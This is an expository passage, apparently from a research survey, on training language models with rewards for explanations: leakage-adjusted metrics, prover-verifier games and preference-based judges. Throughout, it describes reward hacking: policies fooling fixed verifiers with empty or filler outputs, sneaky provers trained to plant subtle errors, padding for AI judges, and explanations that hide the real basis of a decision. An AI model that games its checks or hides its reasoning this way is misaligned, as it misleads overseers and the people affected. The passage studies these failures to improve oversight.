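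The teacher's skill at explaining transferred to a task it had not been trained on, countdown, in which a model must combine several numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. The teacher wrote explanations for 16,000 countdown problems without further training, and a student fine-tuned on them did better than a model trained directly on countdown with reinforcement learning. That model reached only 50.8 percent, compared with 49.2 percent for a model that had seen no countdown examples. This suggests that explaining a known solution is a more general skill than finding one, though the method still needs someone to provide the solutions.

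These tests measure how useful explanations are for training models, not whether a person understands them. During training, the student reads an explanation and predicts a known solution. Other students then learn to write similar explanations and are scored on problems they must solve alone. A trace with hesitations, second attempts and repeated checks can be good training data because the student needs to learn those habits, but a person who only wants to know why the printing formula works may find it tedious.

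### Measuring leakage

Banning explanations that reveal the answer would remove most good ones. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) estimated that about 85 percent of human explanations in a commonsense dataset gave away the answer, as did about 97 percent in a dataset on whether one sentence follows from another. A worked calculation also normally ends with its result. It is more useful to check whether an explanation contributes anything besides the answer.

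Hase and colleagues measure how well an explanation helps a reader predict what a model will output, including when the output is wrong. They call this simulatability. The reader makes three predictions: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If it succeeds from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The score is the reader's improvement over the question alone, computed separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and then averaged:

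LAS = ½ × (average gain for non-leaking explanations + average gain for leaking explanations)

The gain for one explanation is 1 if it makes the reader's wrong prediction right, −1 if it makes a right prediction wrong, and 0 otherwise. In one example, the question is what marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to, and the model explains that "you are likely to be exhausted". The reader could not predict the output "exhaustion" from the question alone but could once it also had the explanation, so the gain is 1. The reader could also predict the output from the explanation alone, so this gain is counted in the leaking group.

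Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and lead the reader to 24 more correct predictions, while the other 20 lead to 2 fewer. The plain improvement is 22 points. LAS averages the two groups' gains of 0.30 and −0.10, which gives 0.10. The leaking explanations still count, but they no longer dominate the result.

Hase and colleagues also turned the idea into a reward, two years before *Rainier*:

reward = α × *p*(output | question, explanation) − (1 − α) × *p*(output | explanation)

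With α at 0.5, an explanation that only states the answer would get a reward of 0 if the reader gave the answer a probability of 0.99 both with and without the question. An explanation that makes sense only alongside the question might lead to probabilities of 0.90 with the question and 0.40 without it, for a reward of 0.25. But a complete worked solution that ends with its answer would also score close to zero. The step-by-step comparison of Cetin and colleagues partly avoids this fault.

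Training with this reward was unstable. LAS rose on both datasets for models that wrote explanations without seeing their own output, and fell on both for models that saw it. Hase and colleagues also collected ratings from paid online workers, but these were no better a guide, because the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked.

LAS can still give a high score to an explanation that merely combines the question and the answer into a sentence. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, use such a sentence as the baseline. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is the refrigerator, the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one model to predict the answer from the baseline and another to predict it from the baseline plus the explanation:

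REV = log *p*(answer | explanation, baseline) − log *p*(answer | baseline)

Suppose the baseline gives the answer a probability of 0.6. An explanation that cold slows decay might raise this to 0.9, for a score of about 0.41. Repeating the baseline would score 0. An argument for keeping mushrooms in a cupboard might lower the probability to 0.3, for a score of about −0.69. A wrong answer can also score positively if the explanation adds new support for it, so Chen and colleagues recommend using REV alongside accuracy.

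However, the baseline already contains the answer, and *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that can read it there has almost no uncertainty left to reduce. If the model already gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, even a perfect explanation can add only 0.01.

Their own method tries to make the reader ignore the leaked words. A small model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and they trace which words it relies on. A small model is useful here because it tends to pick up shortcuts instead of reasoning. Another model then rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, so that the same explanation exists in versions suggesting "true" and "false". Finally, they train the reader on all the versions, with a penalty that favours predictions which work equally well on each. The words that changed are no longer a reliable clue, so the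 reader has to use the rest. The score is the average improvement over a model that sees only the question:

RORA = average of [log *p*(answer | question, explanation) − log *p*(answer | question)]

Jiang and colleagues compared human-written explanations with versions that leak the answer, using a dataset of true-or-false questions. One question asks, in effect, whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The first probability comes from the reader that has learned to ignore leaks. Each measure has its own scale, so values can be compared only within a column.

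| Explanation | No leakage control | LAS | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.121 | 0.024 | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Facts and a stated answer | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.505 | 0.131 | −0.005 | 0.043 |
| Stated answer only | 0.673 | Undefined | 0.147 | 0.038 |

Without leakage control, adding "The answer is True" to the facts multiplies their score by more than five. LAS is undefined when every explanation leaks, because one of its two groups is empty. REV gives its highest score to the stated answer alone. RORA scores the facts almost the same with and without the stated answer, and well above the two empty explanations. It also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human judges, while REV gave the lowest scores to the two models the judges preferred.

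RORA would still be awkward to use as a reward. Its reader learns from the same kind of explanations that it scores, and a policy's explanations change throughout training, so developers would have to keep finding new leaks and retraining the reader. It is more practical for checking explanations from a policy trained with a reward that takes less compute.

### Rewarding criteria that help another judge

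The same test can apply to the reasons behind a judgement. Some reward models write a rubric, a list of criteria, before they choose between two responses. If training rewards only the choice, the rubric may just justify a choice the model would have made anyway. In *Rationale Matters*, Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) therefore give the policy's rubric to a second model, called a proxy. Both models see an image, a question about it and two responses, and the proxy must use the rubric to choose the better response.

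The policy gets +1 if its own choice is right and −1 if it is wrong, another +1 or −1 depending on whether the proxy chooses correctly, and 0.5 for using the required format. A well-formatted output therefore scores 2.5 if both choices are right and −1.5 if both are wrong. A right choice with an unhelpful rubric scores 0.5, the same as a wrong choice with a helpful one. Qiu and colleagues tried seven schemes that made the reward for the policy's choice depend on the proxy's result, and all performed worse than this simple sum.

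| Benchmark | Without proxy reward | With proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 72.17% | 75.22% |
| Multimodal Reward Bench | 85.28% | 85.62% |
| MM-RLHF-Reward Bench | 82.94% | 82.94% |

Almost all of the benefit to the policy's own accuracy came from one benchmark, where it was about 38 of 1,247 comparisons. In part of their discussion, Qiu and colleagues give a lower figure of 80.59 percent for the third benchmark without the proxy reward, but their results table lists that figure for a different model.

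The choice of proxy mattered as much as having one. The best proxy was a 7B model that Qiu and colleagues had fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of following a rubric. Training that proxy further with rewards for correct choices made it a worse guide, and the policy's score on VL-RewardBench fell to 73.38 percent. They suspect that such training lets a proxy reach the right choice through faulty reasoning, so its success would be a poor sign that the rubric is good. A proxy that can't follow an explanation also adds noise to the reward, even when the explanation is good. An untrained 3B proxy reduced the policy's score on MM-RLHF-Reward Bench from 82.94 to 76.48 percent.

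The rubrics also helped judges that were not used in training. One existing reward model scored 67.84 percent on VL-RewardBench with rubrics from the policy trained without a proxy, and 69.86 percent with rubrics from the policy trained with one. Two other judges also improved by 0.4 to 4.3 points, depending on the benchmark.

Qiu and colleagues take this as evidence that the rubrics express general principles of evaluation. They may be right, but the policy writes its rubric after seeing both responses, and its reward doesn't penalize a rubric for giving away which one is better. If the better response happens to mention a red car, a criterion such as "the answer should mention the red car" would help any judge choose it. Testing the rubrics on new pairs of responses to the same question would show whether they do more than identify the better response in the original pair.

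## Rewarding solutions that a verifier can check

A verifier is a model that judges whether a solution is right. It should reject output D in the coat example because of the subtraction error, even though a utility reward gives D some credit. Researchers who reward checkability want explanations that let a weaker verifier tell right solutions from wrong ones. This matters most when the verifier could not have found the answer alone.

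Kirchner and colleagues define checkability by two conditions. Completeness means that a helpful model, the prover, solves every problem correctly and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from a similar prover that is trying to fool it. They aim only to approximate these conditions, because no real model meets either perfectly. A utility reward has no counterpart to soundness, because its reader never has to reject anything.

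Reasoning that is useful to a weaker model is often also easier for it to check. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, gave small models the opening part of reasoning traces from 12 larger models and recorded how often they could finish the problem. They then inserted errors in some complete traces and had a small model judge whether each trace was right. On competition mathematics, the more a larger model's traces helped, the more often the judge was correct when it flagged one as wrong. The rank correlation was 0.90, and 0.84 after controlling for length. On law-school logic puzzles, the judge's flags were also more accurate for models with more helpful traces, but it did not catch more of the errors. On graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared after controlling for length. A small model may lack the facts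 it needs to check a scientific claim, however clearly the trace sets out the argument.

### Why a fixed verifier invites persuasive errors

The simplest way to reward checkability is to train a verifier once and use its verdict as the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines a hack as a wrong output that the verifier accepts. Since the verifier never changes, the set of possible hacks stays the same, but the policy can learn to write them more often. Suppose the policy answers a hard question with a correct solution 1 percent of the time and a hack 3 percent of the time. Both earn a reward of 1, so training reinforces both. Three quarters of the rewarded outputs are wrong from the start.

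A policy can fool a verifier with very crude outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, lists one experiment with an AI judge in which 94 percent of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88 percent of the wrongly accepted outputs were empty.

Some verifier errors are harmless. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to explain decisions under rules written as code, using deliberately weakened verifiers for the reward and an exact one to measure the true score. Rewarding a proxy for whether the explanation was sufficient led to padding, but an AI judge did no damage because its mistakes preserved the ranking of the outputs. A verifier can overrate every output and still train the policy well, provided it doesn't rank persuasive errors above sound solutions.

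Kirchner and colleagues ran into this problem with grade-school mathematics. When they rewarded a prover only with the verifier's score, training could reduce the prover's accuracy on the training problems to below 20 percent. To address this, they repeatedly retrain the verifier on solutions that fool it, and they train a prover to produce those solutions.

### The prover-verifier game

Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games in 2021 for yes-or-no classification. Kirchner and colleagues adapted them into a training method for worked solutions. They used GSM, a set of grade-school word problems with known answers, plus 100,000 synthetic examples made with ChatGPT. They trained the prover on half the problems and the verifier on the other half. Both were GPT-4-family models with some fine-tuning on mathematics, including human-written derivations. In the main experiment, the verifier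 had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

Each round has four steps:

1. The researchers sample solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. They train a verifier to give the right solutions higher scores than the wrong ones.
3. They train a prover with PPO to play two roles. In the helpful role it should solve the problem correctly. In the sneaky role, its prompt tells it to introduce a subtle flaw that changes the answer.
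4. They add the new prover's solutions to the pool for the next verifier.

Both models start again from their original weights in every round, so only the verifier's training data changes. For a right and a wrong solution to the same problem, with verifier scores *V*(right) and *V*(wrong), the verifier's main loss is in effect

loss = −log σ[*V*(right) − *V*(wrong)]

where σ converts the difference into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal and 0.13 when the right solution leads by 2 points. A small extra term keeps the scores centred on zero.

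The prover's reward starts from the verifier's score minus the average score for the batch. If the result is positive, the prover earns it when the answer suits its role and loses the same amount when it doesn't. Every solution at or below the average earns −1. The scores in this example are invented:

| Solution | Score minus average | Reward in helpful role | Reward in sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
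| Right and clear | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Wrong but persuasive | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right but muddled | −0.6 | −1 | −1 |
| Plainly wrong | −1.8 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, a muddled correct solution gets no more reward than a plainly wrong one. This departs from the theory behind the game, which requires every answer that suits the role to get a higher reward than every answer that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gives the verifier's score for any answer that suits the role and −2 otherwise, but it worked less well. The helpful and sneaky solutions soon differed in style, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier can learn to recognise such a style without finding the error. With the reward in the table, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance by the last round.

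The purpose of the sneaky role is to improve the verifier. The program doesn't need it to penalize wrong solutions, because the known answers already allow that. If right solutions happened to sound more confident than wrong ones, the verifier could score confidence, and the helpful prover would learn to sound confident. Once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions sound equally confident, the verifier has to rely on some other difference, ideally the faulty step.

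Kirchner and colleagues also prove a theorem about an idealised game in which the verifier chooses its strategy first and the provers then respond to maximise their reward. An equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy, exists if and only if completeness and soundness can both be met. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, and it does not show that training finds the equilibrium.

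Both conditions also hold for a verifier that solves each problem itself and ignores the reasoning. The game therefore encourages legible writing only if the verifier needs to read the reasoning. In the experiments, training with a verifier as large as the prover produced accurate provers with poor legibility. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to itself, though the verifier's own ability to solve the problems may also have contributed. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute was too weak, and training became unstable.

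In between, verifiers became harder to fool. The researchers attacked them with separately trained sneaky provers for up to 8,000 steps. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the initial round, while one with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4. Some of the errors that fooled the later verifiers were subtle. One sneaky solution correctly calculated 1,150 square feet of wall, but divided that by 400 square feet per gallon and got 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it charged for four gallons of paint instead of three. Another, from round 3, earned a high score despite claiming that November has 11 days.

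### What human checkers gained, and what it cost

To test whether the solutions were also easier for people to check, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors, who made 15,983 judgements. The contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right, without a calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions.

For comparison, the researchers trained another prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions became longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and were eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. The contractors took longer to judge these solutions than those of the original prover and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024).

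Over the rounds of the game, the contractors judged solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, the helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to judge as the original prover's, and many more of them were correct. The original prover had learned from human-written mathematics, so the game mainly preserved a readable style that training for correctness alone would have destroyed.

This readability came with lower accuracy than training for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. According to OpenAI, the game achieved half the accuracy gain of training for correctness alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the final accuracies as 60 percent for the game and 80 percent for correctness alone.

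The evidence for the sneaky prover's contribution is weaker. Contractors' accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds, which suggests that errors that fool a small model also fool people. But this result comes from a pilot with ten contractors who saw the rounds in order over a month, so Kirchner and colleagues warn that learning or fatigue may have affected it. In the same pilot, they tested a simpler method with no assigned roles, in which they repeatedly retrained the verifier and rewarded the prover only for the verifier's score. Human accuracy did not change significantly with this method. The main study did not include it, so it can't show how much of the human benefit came from the sneaky role.

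### Solving first and translating afterwards

Part of the legibility tax may arise because the prover uses its chain of thought both to find the answer and as the solution it shows the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues suggested that one model could solve the problem in whatever way worked best and another could rewrite the result.

Kim and Lee train a solver to produce correct answers, then freeze it. Given a problem and the solver's solution, a translator rewrites the solution so that a small verifier can check it. They call the translator faithful if it keeps the solver's final answer, which is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness to the model's reasoning process. A sneaky translator, which also sees the correct answer, writes a persuasive case for an incorrect answer.

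As in the original game, rounds of training alternate between the verifier and the translators. The translator's reward uses *v*′, the verifier's score rescaled so that each group of four translations has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1:

| Translation | Solver was right | Solver was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the solver's answer | −2 | −2 |
| Keeps it, score at or below average | −2 | −2 |
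| Keeps it, score above average | *v*′ | −*v*′ |

The sneaky translator earns *v*′ for a wrong answer with an above-average score and −2 otherwise.

The last column deals with a problem that the original game didn't have. If the solver is wrong, a translator that keeps its answer has to argue for something false. In Kim and Lee's theory, the translator still gets more reward for being convincing. In their experiments, they reversed the sign, which only partly discourages this. In a group of four, *v*′ can't exceed about 1.73, so a very persuasive version of a wrong solution still loses less than an unpersuasive one. The translator does best by scoring just above average, and it gets no extra reward for making the solver's mistake easy to see.

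Kim and Lee prove that their idealised game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier accepts every translation with a right answer and no text with a wrong one. Unlike Kirchner and colleagues, they don't require the solver to be right every time. This is more realistic, since a model can give checkable solutions to some problems and fail on others.

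In the experiments, the solver and translators were versions of Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2. They trained on 16,000 grade-school problems and tested on 1,024 others:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the original game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 percent of the time, but this is less impressive because the prompt supplied that answer and told the translator to end with it. The 22.3 percent figure probably makes the original game look more harmful to accuracy than it is. Kim and Lee used different models and a modified reward, stopped after four rounds, and gave the prover no space to reason before writing its solution. They acknowledge that this lack of reasoning may be another main cause of the low accuracy.

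Kim and Lee didn't run a human study to test whether the translations are easier to check, which is the more important question. They report that the texts became shorter and more structured, but their own example shows that a translation can leave out a step the checker needs. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question is how many it lent in total. By round 8, the translator calculates 126 for today, then answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator writes almost the same steps and answers 126. A checker has to do the missing addition to tell which answer is right.

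The translator included that addition before its training began. Its reward depends on the final answer and the verifier's score, so it can drop a step that a person might need without losing reward, as long as the verifier doesn't need it.

### When there is no answer key

Both games rely on known answers to label solutions as right or wrong, which rules out most proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses expert judgement instead. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if they were fundamentally flawed. A verifier learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between the two scores.

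The verifier can still exploit that reward by predicting the right score for a bad proof while inventing the faults. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's reports, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores.

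The policy then writes a proof and an assessment of the proof. The proof's score makes up 76 percent of the policy's reward, and the quality of the assessment makes up the other 24 percent. If the proof is worthless, the policy earns 0.24 for a fully accurate assessment and nothing for claiming that the proof is perfect. As the policy improves, the verifier needs harder examples. To label new proofs automatically, the system checks each one many times and confirms the reported faults with the meta-verifier. These labels replaced the human ones in the last two rounds.

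The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, as graded by mathematical experts. It used large amounts of computation to search for and check proofs. These results are strong evidence that a learned verifier can reward valid reasoning without an answer key, provided that experts supply the first labels. They don't show that the proofs are easy to follow, because there was no sneaky prover, the verifier was as large as the policy, and the researchers didn't test whether a weaker model or a non-expert could check the proofs.

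*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2025) generalises the game in another direction, to a range of protocols in which a limited verifier exchanges messages with one or more untrusted provers. A verifier that can ask about a doubtful step doesn't need the prover to have already written it out.

### Checking the solution without checking its source

Even a perfect verifier would establish only that a solution is right. Kirchner and colleagues say that legibility is about whether someone can verify the solution, "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Kim and Lee's system explicitly separates finding the answer from explaining it by using a different model for each.

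In mathematics this may not matter much, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it or how they found it. It matters more when the explanation is supposed to account for a decision. A bank's model might turn down a loan because of the applicant's postcode and then cite a debt that is real, easy to confirm and sufficient to justify the refusal. A verifier would accept that explanation, and the applicant would not learn that the postcode was the reason.

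## Rewarding explanations that people or AI judges approve of

Many explanations cannot be checked against an answer key, such as a shop's reasons for recommending a particular tent or a tutor's explanation of opportunity cost to a teenager. But people can usually tell whether such explanations are clear, relevant and suitable in tone. A reward based on approval uses this ability, including for qualities that nobody knows how to write down as a rule.

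*RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender system trained this way. Most of the reward for its explanations comes from a model trained on preferences, and a rule adds a smaller reward for variety. Human annotators then checked the explanations against seven criteria and rated an explanation as high quality only if it met all seven.

Training at scale needs an automatic substitute for people's approval. This can be a measure of how closely an explanation resembles an expert's, a combined score for several qualities that people value, or a model that imitates people's judgements.

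### Similarity to an expert's explanation

*Shaping Explanations* (Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues, 2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain multiple-choice questions from Italian medical-school entrance exams. Tutors had already written a step-by-step explanation for each question. The researchers trained the model on 28 textbooks, then on the tutors' explanations, and finally with 1,000 steps of GRPO, using six outputs per question.

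The main part of the reward comes from an encoder, a small model that converts a text into a vector, or list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this agreement and equals 1 when the directions are the same. The reward is

similarity reward = 4 × [cos(explanation, tutor's explanation) − cos(explanation, average text)]

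where the average text is the mean vector of a random sample from the dataset. Without the subtraction, nearly every output would score well, because exam explanations all resemble one another. Suppose an explanation has a similarity of 0.85 to the tutor's and 0.65 to the average. It earns 0.80. A vague one with similarities of 0.75 and 0.70 earns only 0.20. GRPO would cancel out a fixed baseline, since it compares outputs for the same question, but this baseline is higher for text that could accompany any question.

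The factor of 4 scales the reward to between 0 and 1, so that it is comparable with the other terms. The total is a plain sum of this reward, 1 point for the right answer, 1 point for the required tags, and a reward for writing something in the reasoning block.

Three AI judges then compared explanations from different versions of the model on logic, mathematics and physics questions. Pappone and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. ROUGE, which appears in two rows, is an older measure of how many words two texts share.

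| Training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Similarity reward | 1554.4 |
| Similarity and ROUGE rewards | 1542.3 |
| ROUGE reward | 1507.1 |
| Textbooks only | 1503.8 |
| Textbooks, then tutors' explanations | 1484.7 |
| AI judge's score as reward | 1480.6 |
| Baseline | 1466.8 |

The similarity reward's rating is 88 points above the baseline's, which under the usual Elo formula means winning about 62 percent of comparisons. Against the combination with ROUGE, it would win about 52 percent, barely more than half. Training the model to imitate the tutors' explanations lowered its rating, while rewarding it for explanations that resembled theirs raised it. In a separate comparison, accuracy was 58.1 percent with the similarity reward and 58.0 percent with either ROUGE or the AI judge, so the choice of explanation reward affected the judges' preferences but not the number of right answers.

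No people rated the explanations, and OnePix Academy, which supplied the textbooks, commissioned the research to improve its own models. Pappone and colleagues also claim better faithfulness, but their judges assessed logic, clarity, completeness and focus, none of which shows how the model reached its answer. The reward also can be no better than the encoder and the reference text, a weakness they partly acknowledge. A sound explanation that uses a different approach from the tutor's may score lower than one that follows the tutor's closely but gets a number wrong.

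### Several scores at once

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, scored explanations without comparing them to a reference. They trained T5-Large, a model with 0.7 billion parameters, to write an explanation and then answer a question. Their method, MARIO, uses four scores:

- Plausibility is the score from 0 to 1 that Vera, a model trained to check commonsense statements, gives the explanation.
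- Diversity is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for three-word and four-word sequences.
- Consistency is a utility reward: the probability a model gives the correct answer after reading the explanation, minus the probability another model gives it from the question alone.
- Correctness is an answer-only reward.

Of the four, plausibility comes closest to a reader's approval.

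If a developer adds such scores together, a high score can make up for a low one. MARIO keeps the scores separate by extending Quark, an earlier method that resembles reinforcement learning. The model writes explanations, and a program sorts them into bins by score and labels each bin. The model learns what kind of text goes with each label, and at test time the developer supplies the label for the best bin. MARIO uses a separate set of labels for each score.

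The model first learned from explanations written by GPT-3. The better of two MARIO variants raised accuracy by 1.5 to 9.1 points on five datasets, compared with a model trained only on this first stage. Human annotators preferred only MARIO's explanation for 67 to 83 percent of questions, depending on the dataset.

Ramnath and colleagues also trained a model without the extra scores, using only its own outputs that ended in a right answer. On one set of science questions, it reached 65.9 percent accuracy, almost the same as MARIO's 66.1 percent. But annotators favoured MARIO's explanations for 70 percent of questions and the other model's for 23 percent, so they were responding to qualities that accuracy did not measure.

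Poorly chosen scores can also reward bad explanations. Ramnath and colleagues tried rewarding factual correctness by asking a larger model whether each explanation was true. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the policy gave a true but useless explanation: "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." Adding the diversity score discouraged this repetition, which scores only about 0.22. But the same sentence written once would score a perfect 1, and the policy began to write incomplete explanations. When asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it only defined hypothermia.

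### Turning comparisons into a reward

Instead of choosing the qualities in advance, developers can collect comparisons and let a preference model infer what people like. The usual approach is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every explanation has a hidden score *r* and that

probability that A is preferred to B = σ[*r*(A) − *r*(B)]

where σ again converts a difference into a probability. If readers choose A over B 73 percent of the time, the scores should differ by 1, and if they choose it 88 percent of the time, by 2. The training loss has the same form as that of Kirchner and colleagues' verifier, except that a reader's choice, not the known answer, determines which text should score higher. The finished model's score for a new explanation serves as the reward. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that trains the policy on the pairs themselves, raising the probability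 of the chosen text relative to the rejected one.

A single comparison records which text was better but not by how much. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* tests whether longer rankings help. Its reward models learned from lists of five explanations of why one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, with the explanations in each list graded from good to nonsense. In one example, the task is to explain why a man playing guitar on stage is a musician performing. A model trained by regression to predict each grade gave the best explanation 0.51 and a sentence about penguin migration 0.48, while a model trained on the whole ranking gave them 0.91 and 0.13.

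| Reward model's training | PPO steps to converge | Quality out of 5 | Explanations with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Did not converge | 2.9 | 34% |
| Pairs | 3,200 | 3.2 | 18% |
| Whole rankings | 1,000 | 4.1 | 9% |

Unlike GRPO, this PPO training does not divide scores by their standard deviation, so nearly equal scores give the policy almost nothing to learn from. However, people wrote only the best explanation in each list, while templates produced the other four and the researchers fixed their order. A reward model can learn to recognise a template without learning what makes one human explanation better than another, so the large gap between scores may shrink on realistic data.

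### AI judges with a list of criteria

Developers can use an AI judge to score explanations instead of collecting human comparisons. They often give the judge a rubric so that it doesn't rely on a general impression. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, based on a reference answer, and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For a question about chest pain, an essential criterion might be that the response advises urgent care. A judge then scored each response against the rubric, and GRPO used the score as the reward.

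This method depends heavily on the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. It may improve style more than substance. In a small experiment in *Autorubric* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter policy trained on rubric scores for complex instructions improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unmet. A policy may also learn to produce outputs that score well with the judge without being better. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that a small judge's scores kept rising after accuracy had peaked, as the policy filled its outputs with brackets and web-page tags.

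An AI judge's preferences can also differ from what helps people decide. When Shu and colleagues asked one to choose between explanations of AI-written texts, 84 percent of the explanations it chose still focused on features associated with human writing.

### Modelling a range of judgements

Readers may disagree about whether an explanation is convincing or confusing, but a single score from a preference model hides this disagreement. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) tries to model the whole range of judgements. Its method trains a policy to explain a decision, such as a move in a computer game or an answer to a multiple-choice question. The policy does not see the decision, so it can't simply restate it.

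Three language models read the situation and the explanation, and each assigns a probability to every possible decision. An explanation is good if the models can infer the true decision. This is closer to a utility reward than to asking judges what they like, but Yang and colleagues use the three models as imperfect substitutes for a varied human audience.

A fourth model learns to produce similar judgements by a technique called flow matching. Let *z*₀ be a list of random numbers, one per possible decision, and *z*₁ the list of scores from one of the three judges. Training picks a random point on the straight line between them:

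*z*ₜ = *t* × *z*₁ + (1 − *t*) × *z*₀, with *t* between 0 and 1

The flow model takes this point, the situation and the explanation as input, and learns to predict the direction *z*₁ − *z*₀. After training, it can start from new random numbers and follow its predicted directions to a new set of scores. Different starting points lead to different scores, which represent different opinions. The reward is the average score of the true decision, plus 1 at the end if the predicted decision is right. Each sentence gets credit according to how much it raises the average score.

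Averaging discards much of what the flow model was built to capture. An explanation that everyone finds fairly convincing can earn the same reward as one that fully convinces half the audience and confuses the other half.

Yang and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why the method should work. It assumes that an AI judgement is a human judgement plus random noise. The claimed limit on the flow's distance from the human judgements is

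ε + *L* × √(number of decisions) × |σ − σᵣ|

where ε is the error in fitting the AI judgements, *L* measures how far the flow can stretch differences and is often close to 1, σ is the spread of the starting numbers, and σᵣ is the spread of the noise. If the two spreads are equal, only ε remains. This is hard to reconcile with the definitions in the theorem. A flow that fits the AI judgements perfectly reproduces them with their noise, so it should be as far from the human judgements as they are. The assumption is doubtful too, because AI judges can share a bias, such as a liking for confident prose, and such a bias is not random noise.

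The experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. On a set of mathematics problems, GPT-4o inferred the right decision from 80.4 percent of the explanations when the flow model supplied the reward, compared with 69.4 percent when the three judges' scores were used directly. Hiding explicit statements of the decision lowered the 80.4 percent only to 76.8, so explanations that give away the answer account for little of the result. The flow model also corrected some of the judges' mistakes. When an explanation had misled the judges, the flow model picked the true decision about 80 percent of the time if another AI model rated the explanation sound, but only about 5 percent of the time if that model rated it faulty.

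Yang and colleagues then asked 45 people to infer the answers to mathematics problems from explanations. ReFT, one of the methods compared, combines supervised training on reasoning with reinforcement learning.

| Method | Correct inferences | Voted most logical | Voted most actionable | Voted least demanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-matching reward | 89.2% | 60% | 46% | 60% |
| ReFT | 63.5% | 23% | 26% | 22% |
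| DPO | 59.1% | 17% | 28% | 18% |

The lead of almost 26 points is large, but each person reviewed only three samples. The reviewers also didn't see explanations from a model trained directly on the judges' scores, so this test can't show how much the flow model contributed. Because the policy had to work out each answer before it could justify it, some of the lead may come from better mathematics instead of better explaining.

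### What a preference model can't see

A preference model scores only the text of an explanation. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that it therefore can't distinguish reasoning that produced the answer from a justification invented afterwards. This is most dangerous when people care how the policy reached its answer, because a policy that breaks a rule can get a higher reward for an explanation that hides the violation than for one that discloses it.

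Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, built two tasks that create this temptation. In Math Book, the model answers a multiple-choice algebra problem. Its prompt contains solved problems, including the one it has to answer, and an instruction not to use the solutions. In BiasQA, the model chooses a male or female pronoun for a sentence about a person with a stated profession, such as a toolmaker, and its prompt includes an instruction not to rely on stereotypes.

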